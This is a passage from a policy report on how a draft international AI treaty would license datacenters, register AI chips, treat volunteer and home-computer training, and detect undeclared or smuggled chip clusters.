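| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | At least eight B200s per participant | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | Mostly gaming and workstation cards | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these training runs, which anyone with the hardware could join without approval. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1 percent on a standard test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. The run used nearly half of MIRI's training cap. But it is weak evidence about home computers, because each participant used eight B200s, which alone exceed MIRI's limit and would already have been in a declared facility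 under the draft.

Pluralis-8B is the better test. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 outside machines took part in the training run over 40 days, with at most about 60 connected at once. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 percent of the machines. The run got 63 percent as much training out of each unit of computing power as H100s in a datacenter would have.

Few of these machines were ordinary home computers. The median one had 504 GB of system memory, while a gaming PC typically has 32 or 64 GB. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, also ran more than 40 machines of its own throughout the run. The run shows that scattered gaming cards can train a model of 8.6 billion parameters, but it does not yet show that households can do so.

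At the same pace, the project would take about three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 130 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the draft's lower cap on further training of existing models.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest runs overall. It doubts that they will catch up this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Epoch AI compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak had 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, splitting a run over 10,000 machines might waste five-sixths of that, but the rest would still be three times MIRI's cap.

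That is far below the largest datacenter runs, so Aguirre's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect it. For MIRI it is a gap, which the draft tries to close. The draft exempts a volunteer with one card, but it also counts chips that people network "to perform workloads together". The contributors' machines on Pluralis-8B had about 3.1 terabytes of graphics memory between them, more than twice the limit, so if that memory counts they were a covered cluster with no building to declare. The run also passed 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. In effect, the draft would ban such projects. Article VIII also restricts research into training methods that would make it possible to build superintelligence outside monitored sites.

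A law could enforce this by putting the duty to report on whoever organises the run, not on the volunteers who lend their graphics cards. A public project has to recruit strangers, and Pluralis checked each machine before admitting it and kept a record of who had joined. This approach works for projects that operate in the open, as all three of these did.

### Privacy at home

Scher and colleagues don't explain why monitoring home computers would be wrong, but there are clear objections based on privacy and consent. An inspector checking whether a computer is training a model needs some view of what it is doing, and a home computer also holds its owner's letters, photographs, medical results and bank details. Datacenter operators agree to inspection as a condition of doing business, but people who bought a graphics card to play games have not.

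The law also treats homes differently. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that city housing inspectors needed a warrant to enter a flat whose tenant refused them. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that agents had carried out a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from marijuana grow lamps. Heat can also reveal a cluster of AI chips, so police would probably need a warrant to scan a house for one with a thermal camera.

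A limit based on quantity avoids most of this, because hardly any household could exceed it. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s, at 575 watts each, draw about 22 kilowatts, around 18 times what an average American home uses. Somebody who installed that many in a garage would be running a small datacenter, and a warrant based on sales records would be a reasonable response. The objection becomes serious only if the limit is set so low that ordinary computers exceed it.

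### How long an exemption can last

The exemption works as long as a single home computer can do little. Better cards are a minor threat to it compared with better algorithms. The RTX 5090 is about 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, which Nvidia released a little over two years earlier. The table estimates how long it would be until one top gaming card could train as good a model as 16 H100s can now, if cards kept improving at that pace.

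| Fall in the computation needed for a given ability | Years until one gaming card matches 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 7 |
| Threefold a year | 3 |
| Sixfold a year | 2 |

If research continued as usual, the exemption would last two or three years, less time than many people keep a computer. It could last for decades if the draft's restrictions on research held almost completely. Even slow progress despite the restrictions, at 1.5-fold a year, would end it within a decade. These estimates ignore memory limits, which would make the exemption last longer for a single card, and volunteers pooling their cards, which would shorten it.

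An agreement that exempts home computers therefore depends more on stopping research than on its hardware rules. Scher and colleagues even suggest that governments might restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. That would be awkward for the games industry, because new games generate part of each image with the same matrix circuits that AI training uses.

Manufacturers could also limit what new cards can do. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, by halving the mining speed of some models. Miners regained full speed in a little over a year. A limit on AI training would face more determined opponents, slow some games, and not affect the cards already in people's homes. Because cards stay in use for years, a government that expected to need the limit in 2032 would have to get limited cards into shops before 2030.

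## How would facilities be licensed and their chips registered?

MIRI's draft treaty has detailed rules for registering chips but no procedure for licensing a building. A government declares a facility to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the treaty's technical agency, and monitoring begins. Each country would have to set its own licensing procedure by law. Regulators of nuclear plants and radioactive materials already have such procedures, and most of their steps would apply to a datacenter.

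### From application to opening inventory

An operator seeking a licence for a new datacenter with 10,000 H100s would apply to a national authority before any chips arrived. The application would name the owner of the building, the owner of the servers and whoever controls the network. These are often three separate companies, and the licence has to bind them all. The application would also describe the guards, the power supply and every data line leaving the site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any facility within 12 hours, so remote sites might not qualify.

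On their first visit, inspectors would compare the building with the plans. The quickest test is to check the power supply. Ten thousand H100s need about 12 megawatts, so an operator with that many chips and a 30-megawatt supply should be able to explain what the other 18 megawatts are for.

The opening inventory comes next. Inspectors should switch the chips on, because dummy equipment could pass a count of boxes. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, who allegedly diverted Nvidia servers to China and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Ansari explains that Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at manufacture, and the chip can use these keys to prove its identity to another computer.

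Checking every chip would be slow. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, allow up to ten minutes of staff time per chip, which comes to about 1,670 hours for this site. Ten inspectors would need four weeks. A random sample is much faster, and Fist and Grunewald give the formula for its size:

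n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of chips on the list, N is the number of false entries the inspectors want to be able to detect, and p is how confident they want to be. If 100 of the 10,000 entries are false, a sample of 229 chips has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, and takes about 38 hours to check. If only 17 are false, which is enough for a covered cluster somewhere else, the sample has to be about 1,350 chips and takes 225 hours. Ten inspectors could do that in three days. That is reasonable for an opening inventory but too much to repeat every month.

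### Conditions of the licence

Article VII requires continuous monitoring at every declared site and lets the CTB choose the methods. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors present.

Equipment can replace some of those people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals in place. A seal is a tag that shows whether something has been opened. Sealing doors, spare-parts cages and unused network ports makes more sense than sealing each of the 1,250 servers at the example site. Sealing every server would take about a twentieth as many seals as the IAEA uses worldwide, and technicians would have to break several a day to reach failed chips.

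A licence could specify a floor plan that provides the separation between AI chips and other computers requested in the draft. The AI chips would sit in one hall with the storage and network equipment they need. That hall would have its own power meter and network line, and anything else would go on the other side of a wall.

Approving training runs would take up much of the inspectors' time. With all its chips on one job, the site would pass 10²² FLOP, the threshold for approval, in about 17 minutes. The *Article IV* page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, another version of MIRI's text, requires a report before each such run, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The current draft also limits these runs to methods on an approved list. A company that retrains the same fraud-detection model every week would file nearly the same report 52 times a year,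 so a standing approval for repeated jobs would save work for both the company and the inspectors.

### Renewal, suspension and closure

The draft sets no expiry date for a declared facility. A yearly renewal would be useful mainly as an occasion for a full stock check. The NRC requires such a check of companies that hold dangerous radioactive sources, which must compare their stock with the official record each January and sign the result.

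Suspension has a firmer basis in the text, because Article VII requires owners to switch off any chips that the CTB can't monitor well enough. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. At about $6,200 a year for each H100, the example site would lose about $170,000 a day on idle chips alone. Only member states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI, so the company has no appeal of its own. National law should provide one and require the authority to tell the operator what evidence would end the suspension.

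An operator that closes a site would keep its licence and duties until every chip had gone to another licensed site or inspectors had certified its destruction. The draft has a similar rule for chip factories, where monitoring ends only after the CTB has overseen the closure.

### What goes into the register

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would give the CTB a register of its covered clusters, and update it at least every 90 days. For each cluster, the register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, and serial numbers "or other unique identifiers where available", as well as their interconnects (the cables and switches that join the chips).

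Serial numbers should be the easy part of registering chips. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate the oversight of computing power, notes that most makers of AI chips already issue them. But makers don't all number their products in the same way. UNIDROIT's *Revised Draft Regulations* (2024) address this problem for a planned international register of lenders' and lessors' rights in mining, farming and construction machines. They make the manufacturer's serial number the main identifier if it follows the international standard, and treat other numbers separately.

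The draft's list omits the owner and the operator. Without them, an inspector who finds a chip missing doesn't know whom to ask, and a bank or leasing company can't tell whether its property is still where the customer said it was. Drafters should add both, along with the seller and each chip's rack.

Fist and Grunewald propose a narrower registry, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that would cover only chips exported from the United States under export controls. Owners would report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks BIS would draw serial numbers at random, and the owners would have a few days to post those chips to one of 30 American trade offices abroad, too little time to fetch a chip back from China. BIS staff would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two.

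By one estimate, inspecting 1 chip in 2,000 each year would give BIS 90 percent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more chips in any six-month period. The programme would cost about $11 million a year, with capacity for 30,000 inspections.

Sampling works much less well for the small clusters that MIRI wants to control. With 20 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to check about 46,000 to have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing, and 2.7 million to notice that 17 were. Worldwide sampling can catch a government that diverts tens of thousands of chips, but smaller thefts will show up only in the accounts of individual sites.

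### Three months at a 10,000-chip site

Those accounts would change every day, because chips break. While training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption meant a failed chip, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day, or 426 in each 90-day reporting period. This is an upper estimate, because Meta traced only about 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and some of those involved a cable or a switch instead of a chip. Fist and Grunewald expect about 5 percent of datacenter chips to fail each year, which would be about 123 per period at the same site.

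The table shows the site over one period at the higher rate. The numbers of repairs, sales and leases are invented, but each kind of event is ordinary.

| Event | Who files | Change in the site's count |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, including 150 spares | Operator | 10,150 |
| Technicians repair 100 failed chips on site | Operator, in its maintenance log | 0 |
| 300 failed chips go back to the maker under warranty | Operator and maker | −300 |
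| 290 replacements arrive | Maker and operator | +290 |
| Inspectors witness the destruction of 26 chips | Operator and inspectors | −26 |
| The operator sells ten eight-chip servers to another licensed site | Both sites | −80 |
| A leasing company delivers eight eight-chip servers | Leasing company and operator | +64 |
| A customer rents 1,000 chips remotely for a month | Operator, as a customer record | 0 |
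| Closing stock | Operator | 10,098 |

If inspectors then count 10,095 chips, three are missing, and the serial numbers show which three.

A failed chip stays in the count until it moves to another site or inspectors certify its destruction, so an operator can't report working chips as failed and sell them. A warranty replacement normally has a different serial number, so staff would record a return and a delivery instead of a repair.

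The draft's transfer rule, which requires 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval, suits sales much better than repairs. If the operator collected failed chips for two weeks and then gave notice, the oldest would wait four weeks and about 90 would pile up in the cage. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, requires only 24 hours' notice of a domestic transfer of high-risk radioactive sources and seven days' notice of an export, according to its *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025*. Holders must also report a delivery within two days. The CTB could approve a repair route once a year, with a limit on the size of each shipment, and have the operator file serial numbers on the day the chips leave. The 14-day rule would still apply to sales and to any new destination.

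The repair centre would need a licence too, because one site of this size would send it more than 16 chips a week, making its workshop a covered cluster. The maker's warehouse and any dealer with a few servers in stock would need one for the same reason. The draft's ban on salvaging parts without permission, read strictly, would also stop a repair centre from reusing a heat sink. An annex could limit the ban to processors and memory.

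Leased chips belong to one company and sit in another's building, so the register has to record who holds each chip as well as who owns it. The NRC tracks radioactive sources by possession. When a hospital sends a device to its maker for service, both must report the transfer, even if the hospital's technician waits at the factory and takes the device home the same day. Renting out a chip remotely would not change its entry, because the chip doesn't move, but the operator would keep the customer's name and hours of use for inspectors to check.

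Sales to small owners create a gap in the records. If a licensed site sells one server to a company with no other AI chips, the buyer is below the reporting limit, so nobody confirms that the server arrived. The NRC had this problem with radioactive sources that were too weak for mandatory tracking but that licensees had entered voluntarily. When a licensee sent one back to the manufacturer, it stayed in the licensee's inventory because the manufacturer didn't have to record its arrival. NRC's *National Source Tracking System* (2010), a blog for the system's users, describes the software update that eventually removed such entries. For chips, requiring small buyers to confirm delivery once would be safer.

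### Checking the register against makers' records

The operator supplies most of this information, so the authority needs a second source. The sales records that Scher and colleagues want governments to collect can be that source if they come from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo as well as from chipmakers. Nvidia's records may show only that it shipped a batch of H100s to a server maker, whose own records show which customer received each chip.

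Every chip that a maker has shipped should be traceable by serial number to the register, a destruction certificate, a dealer's stock or a small exempt holding. If the company with three servers in its back room declares only 16 of its 24 H100s, the server maker's records include the serial numbers of the other eight, and the company has to produce those chips or a record of their sale.

Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of invoices, since complete sales records would reveal which customers were expanding.

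Exempting small holdings weakens the register, because an unlisted serial number may belong to a university with one server or to a smuggler. Registering every datacenter chip, whatever the size of the holding, would let the authority tell them apart. *OHGOOD* also favours a broad register at the start, because officials can remove chips more easily than they can add them later.

New chips would be simpler to register, because monitors would already be tracking each one from the factory, and the register could list it before it had an owner. Ansari considers a chip registry achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips this advanced in 2023.

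### Location checks between visits

A register updated quarterly can be three months out of date. Remote location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server, could shorten that delay to a day. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Since such a check can't tell nearby buildings apart, it would mainly be used to find chips that have stopped responding. If the site has 10,098 chips and 9,940 respond, the other 158 should all be spares or failed chips waiting in the cage. An inspector could compare the responses with the register from an office and ask about any chip that is listed as running but didn't respond.

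Delay checks don't work on broken or boxed chips, which can't respond. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that the method gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing. Video inspections could cover some of that time, but she notes that a dishonest owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI. She recommends using delay checks to detect problems and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another machine at the declared site respond in its place. Few companies could extract a key, but a government might be able to.

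An international register would also need the same check on Huawei's chips. Neither the United States nor China would accept a tool that only the other country's manufacturer controlled, so the CTB would have to run the servers itself or let each country run its own.

### How well existing registers work

Governments already keep registers of dangerous goods, and most errors in them are mundane. The closest model for a chip register is the National Source Tracking System, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened to users in December 2008. It covers the two most dangerous categories of radioactive sources, which hospitals, factories and laboratories use in sealed capsules.

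| Register | Size | When holders report a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Source Tracking System | More than 70,000 sources under 1,400 licences (2010) | By the end of the next business day | Clerical errors; weaker sources not tracked |
| Canada's sealed source register | 95,239 high-risk sources tracked (2025) | Before a transfer and after a delivery | Late or incomplete reports |
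| IAEA nuclear accounts | More than 700 facilities | Monthly, through governments | Measurement error in liquids and powders |
| Chemical Weapons Convention declarations | 97 production plants | In an opening declaration, then yearly | Governments leave things out |
| MIRI's draft | Up to about 20 million chips | 14 days before a transfer; all other changes within 90 days | Nobody has tried it |

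The NRC's blog lists common mistakes in reporting radioactive sources. The receiving company reports a delivery but the sender forgets to report the shipment, most often when both belong to the same group. Licensees enter a device with 100 sources as a single item. They record a return to the manufacturer as a disposal, although only a licensed disposal site can dispose of a source. These mistakes would probably recur with chips, especially the miscounting, because an eight-chip server looks like one item.

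Software could prevent most of them. The register could block a transfer from closing until both sides had filed, and it could read serial numbers directly from the servers. Canadian licensees now file 99 percent of their transactions online. CNSC inspectors checked tracking during 72 inspections in 2025 and found the licensee compliant in 66. Of the other six cases, four concerned reporting periods, one the tracking of movements and one incomplete records. Canadians lost eight radioactive sources to theft or carelessness that year, all in the two least dangerous categories, and recovered none.

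A chip register would handle far more traffic. The NRC's inspector general found that the American system handled about 200 transactions a day. If chips failed as often as Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly, 20 million of them would have about 9,500 failures a day. Exchanging every failed chip would create about 19,000 movements a day, at two per exchange. At the 5 percent annual failure rate, there would be about 5,500. Either volume is small for a modern database but large for an agency that plans to approve each movement by hand.

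The work for each operator looks manageable. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), the NRC expects 977 licensees to send it 17,825 reports a year and to spend 2,181 hours on them, or about seven minutes a report. At that pace, one person would need a little over two weeks each quarter to report the 760 movements in the example, and much less time with scanning.

Records also become inaccurate when nobody checks them. World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* reports that a random audit of the NRC's own property found errors in 38 to 44 percent of the records for items at its headquarters. The audit covered items costing up to $50,000, which would include an H100. The agency applied much stricter rules to radioactive sources than to its own equipment, which is probably why the source register is more accurate.

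The cut-off between tracked and untracked radioactive sources has caused the most serious trouble. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the NRC add the next category down to the system. In a test published in 2016, its investigators used a fake company to get a licence for one smaller source, then altered the licence to order a second. Together, the two would have been dangerous enough to require tracking. Someone could similarly build a covered cluster from several exempt purchases of chips.

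A chip register would avoid the measurement errors that complicate nuclear accounting, because chips are separate, numbered objects. The IAEA adds deliveries of nuclear material to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what inspectors measure. At plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, small measurement errors accumulate. In 2003, Japanese officials said that 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at the Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3 percent of what it had separated since 1977. They later attributed most of the gap to waste and miscalculation. In a chip register, a gap of even one chip would mean either a paperwork mistake or a missing chip.

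A register can omit whole sites even if every entry in it is correct, so the authority also has to search for clusters that nobody declared. Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention have been incomplete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, then amended its declaration at least 17 times as inspectors asked about things it had omitted. In 2011 Libya's new government declared mustard gas that Muammar Gaddafi's government had left out.

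### Who files and who can read the register

The draft requires governments to file. In practice, the operator of each building would report to its national authority, which would check the entries and send them to the CTB. The operator is the best choice because it controls access to the building. Chip owners who rent space there should receive a copy of their own entries and be required to correct any errors.

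Under Article X, the CTB must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also give everything it receives, including the registers, to the United States and China without filtering. Scher and colleagues think both powers will insist on doing their own analysis. The draft gives other members no equivalent right, so the CTB would send details of a French or Indian cloud company's chips, addresses and network layout to Washington and Beijing, while the company's own government would receive nothing comparable about American or Chinese facilities.

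Serial numbers reveal little by themselves, but rivals can tell how much computing power a company has from the number of chips at a site, and the way the company connects them may be a valuable trade secret. The IAEA has long held information of this kind. Its agreements with governments require it to protect industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues note that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. UNIDROIT's draft rules also restrict the use of register data for marketing. A chip register should copy this modest protection, because sellers could use a list of every datacenter's ageing chips to find customers.

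Operators could use a technique from cryptography to file a short code for each chip instead of its serial number, which would reduce what the CTB has to hold. The operator would compute the code from the serial number and a secret random number, and nobody could work backwards from the code to the serial number. When inspectors picked an entry, the operator would show them the chip and reveal both numbers. The inspectors would check that the numbers produce the code, so the operator couldn't substitute another chip after filing. But the CTB couldn't notice two countries listing the same chip, and only the national authority could match serial numbers with sales records. This method would suit commercial sites in smaller countries. The United States and China would probably refuse it from each other, because the point of the exchange is that neither has to trust the other's authority.

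Military sites need a more limited entry. For the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites under a classified agreement. A weapons laboratory could similarly declare its location, total computing capacity and power supply in a classified annex, without disclosing its network layout.

### What a false entry costs

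The draft sets penalties for governments and mostly leaves penalties for companies to national law. A member that suspects a false entry can ask the other government for an explanation, and that government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which can include sabotage and military strikes. The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so it seems unlikely to rule against either of them.

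For companies, existing law already provides serious penalties. In the United States, lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and a wilful breach of export controls up to 20. Under UNIDROIT's rules, anyone who files an incorrect registration remains liable for it in civil law. Article X also protects employees who report falsified declarations and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them. These protections may deter more than the prison terms, because hiding a false inventory at a large site would require everyone who works in the hall to stay silent.

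Most wrong entries will be honest mistakes. If clerks at the example site got 1 percent of their 760 entries wrong each quarter, about 30 would be wrong by the end of the year, nearly twice the 16 chips anyone may hold without a licence. Prosecuting such errors would give operators a reason to hide them. An operator that reports its own mistake should not be fined. If inspectors find the mistake, the operator should have a few days to produce the chip and should pay a small fine only if it can't. Once the missing chips at a site add up to more than 16 H100s, they could form a covered cluster somewhere else, so the authority should treat the case as a possible diversion, with a full inventory and a police investigation.

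### Is the register itself a target?

A complete list of the world's AI datacenters would be useful to anyone who wanted to attack them. Scher and colleagues deliberately accept part of this risk. They want chips gathered in known places because that makes them easier to watch and, "if necessary", to disable, and they expect the threat to deter governments from breaking the agreement. A country that joins would therefore be telling its possible attackers where its datacenters are.

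Iran's experience shows why a government might hesitate to declare its facilities. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had declared to the IAEA and inspectors had visited for years. Declaring the plant did not protect it, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. But the attackers did not need IAEA files to find Fordow, because American, British and French leaders had announced its existence in 2009.

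Listing a large datacenter in a register adds little to what a hostile government already knows. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power lines, and companies publicise many large sites. A register reveals more about a site with 500 chips in an industrial estate, where the danger is burglary. Those chips cost about $15 million at 2025 prices, and a thief could drive them away in a van.

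Splitting the register would limit the damage from a leak. One database could hold addresses, another serial numbers and a third security plans, with different staff cleared for each. The public would see only national totals. Sites with fewer than 1,000 chips could give the CTB only their city and chip count, while the national authority kept the address and would have to hand it over before an inspection.

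MIRI's plan to move small clusters into larger sites would make a leaked register less revealing, because it would remove most of the obscure addresses. But destroying one datacenter that held the chips of 50 universities would do far more harm than destroying a single campus machine room, and an attacker could find the datacenter without the register.

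## Could undeclared clusters be found?

Some owners would not declare their clusters, so the rule also depends on whether anyone could find them. Estimates of the smallest cluster a search could find differ by a factor of about 600. Koopmanschap and Barten put it near 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents within two years.

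### Heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of it, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In American survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43 percent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore stands out on a satellite image.

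A site with 1,000 H100s would be hard to identify from the outside. Equipment makers' standard designs for that size use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings, roughly 180,000 out of some six million, have central chillers. An inspector who visited one every working day would need 750 years to see them all. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures still show only the exteriors.

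The main test of satellite detection used a small sample. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that picks out datacenters in satellite images. It recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single open-source study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule out detecting smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

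The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, equivalent to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. False alarms also matter, because if such a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of the United States would leave about 6,000 ordinary buildings to check.

Satellite detection becomes less useful as chips become more efficient, because a site with the same computing capacity uses less power and gives off less heat. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's datacenter in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of computing equipment, and by late 2028 should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts. At those ratios, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would provide about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 22,900 in late 2028.

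### Power records

AI clusters can draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. A utility could search its records for that pattern, but many other customers share it. At 10 megawatts, they include smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts, or about 100 H100s, a cluster's load looks like that of a business with a lot of refrigeration, and the United States has millions of commercial customers of about that size.

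Power data work best as a second source. A plain warehouse with an unexplained 10-megawatt load is worth inspecting even if its roof looks ordinary. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a datacenter. But a site that generates its own electricity never appears in a utility's records.

Other remote methods add little to a search. The heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications may reveal nothing. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment have to be close to the site, so somebody must already suspect the site before placing them.

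### Counting chips and their owners

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because so few companies make the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the largest public attempt to find out who owns them. The count that Koopmanschap and Barten used left 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips untraced. Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million of the untraced chips to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is lower.

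The figures describe the end of 2025. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents in the group for everyone else and inflated the total. If Koopmanschap and Barten's figures predate the correction, that group shrinks to about 2.4 million. The stock has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would be around 50 million by the end of 2026, and the same untraced share would be about 11 million.

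Epoch AI's tracing is also much less precise than an inventory. Without invoices, Epoch AI infers who owns what from Nvidia's revenue reports, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of large technology companies. The dataset does not cover where the chips are. A separate Epoch AI project used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites, but these held only about 15 percent of the world's stock.

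A government could learn much more, because it can order sellers to hand over their records. Most of the chips that Epoch AI can't attribute are probably not hidden. Epoch AI says the likely owners include AI-focused cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that run their own servers. Server makers know these customers by name. The largest of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active datacenter capacity, enough for more than half a million H100s.

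### Smuggled chips

Sales records reliably identify only a chip's first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues had assumed between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the rest, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and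 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because both rely on press reports and some of the cases overlap.

In one of those cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers with only about 86,000. Comparing delivery records with the on-site count revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where they had gone. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

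Customs records can reveal smuggling too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Each country's figures would have looked ordinary on their own.

The smuggled chips would make more than 40,000 clusters of 16 H100s. Reselling them is legal in China, so their owners could declare them to Chinese officials without admitting to a crime there. But under MIRI's draft, the declarations would also reach Washington, and might expose the owners' suppliers to prosecution. The United States would probably find more of these chips if it promised not to use declarations as evidence.

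### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of finding clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 16 H100-equivalents, with separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for other governments checking its work. They rate no method as useful for finding a single chip. In the table, "strong" means their "very useful" and "partial" means their "somewhat useful".

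| Method | Government searching at home | Other governments checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong down to 16 | Strong down to 16 |
| Sales and supply records | Strong down to 1,000, partial down to 16 | Strong down to 16 |
| Inspections | Strong down to 100, partial at 16 | Strong down to 100, partial at 16 |
| Informants and interviews | Strong down to 100, partial at 16 | Partial at all sizes |
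| Satellite and aerial images | Strong down to 10,000, partial at 1,000 | Strong down to 10,000, partial at 1,000 |
| Power data | Partial down to 10,000 | Strong down to 10,000 |
| Black-market monitoring | Partial at 1,000, strong at 100 and 16 | Strong from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Undercover sales and purchases | Strong at 100 and 16 | No use |
| Buying or storing owners' chips | Partial at 1,000, strong at 100 and 16 | Partial at all sizes |
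| Whistleblowers | Partial at all sizes | Strong at all sizes |
| Tracking through chip software | Partial at 100 and 16 | Partial at 100 and 16 |

The table shows that neither Scher and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites or power data to find a cluster of 100 H100s. Their estimates differ because Scher and colleagues describe a government that can compel sellers and owners to answer, while Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 mainly on what an outsider can see. Koopmanschap and Barten think sales records, permits and informants might help below 10,000, but they add that small sites have fewer employees and leave fewer traces.

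Satellites couldn't detect the company with 24 H100s in its back room, because its servers use only about as much power as a few commercial ovens. But an official with the server maker's sales records could find the chips in an afternoon. If the company refused entry, the official could get a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to have a warrant when an employer objects, but didn't require evidence of a specific violation to get one.

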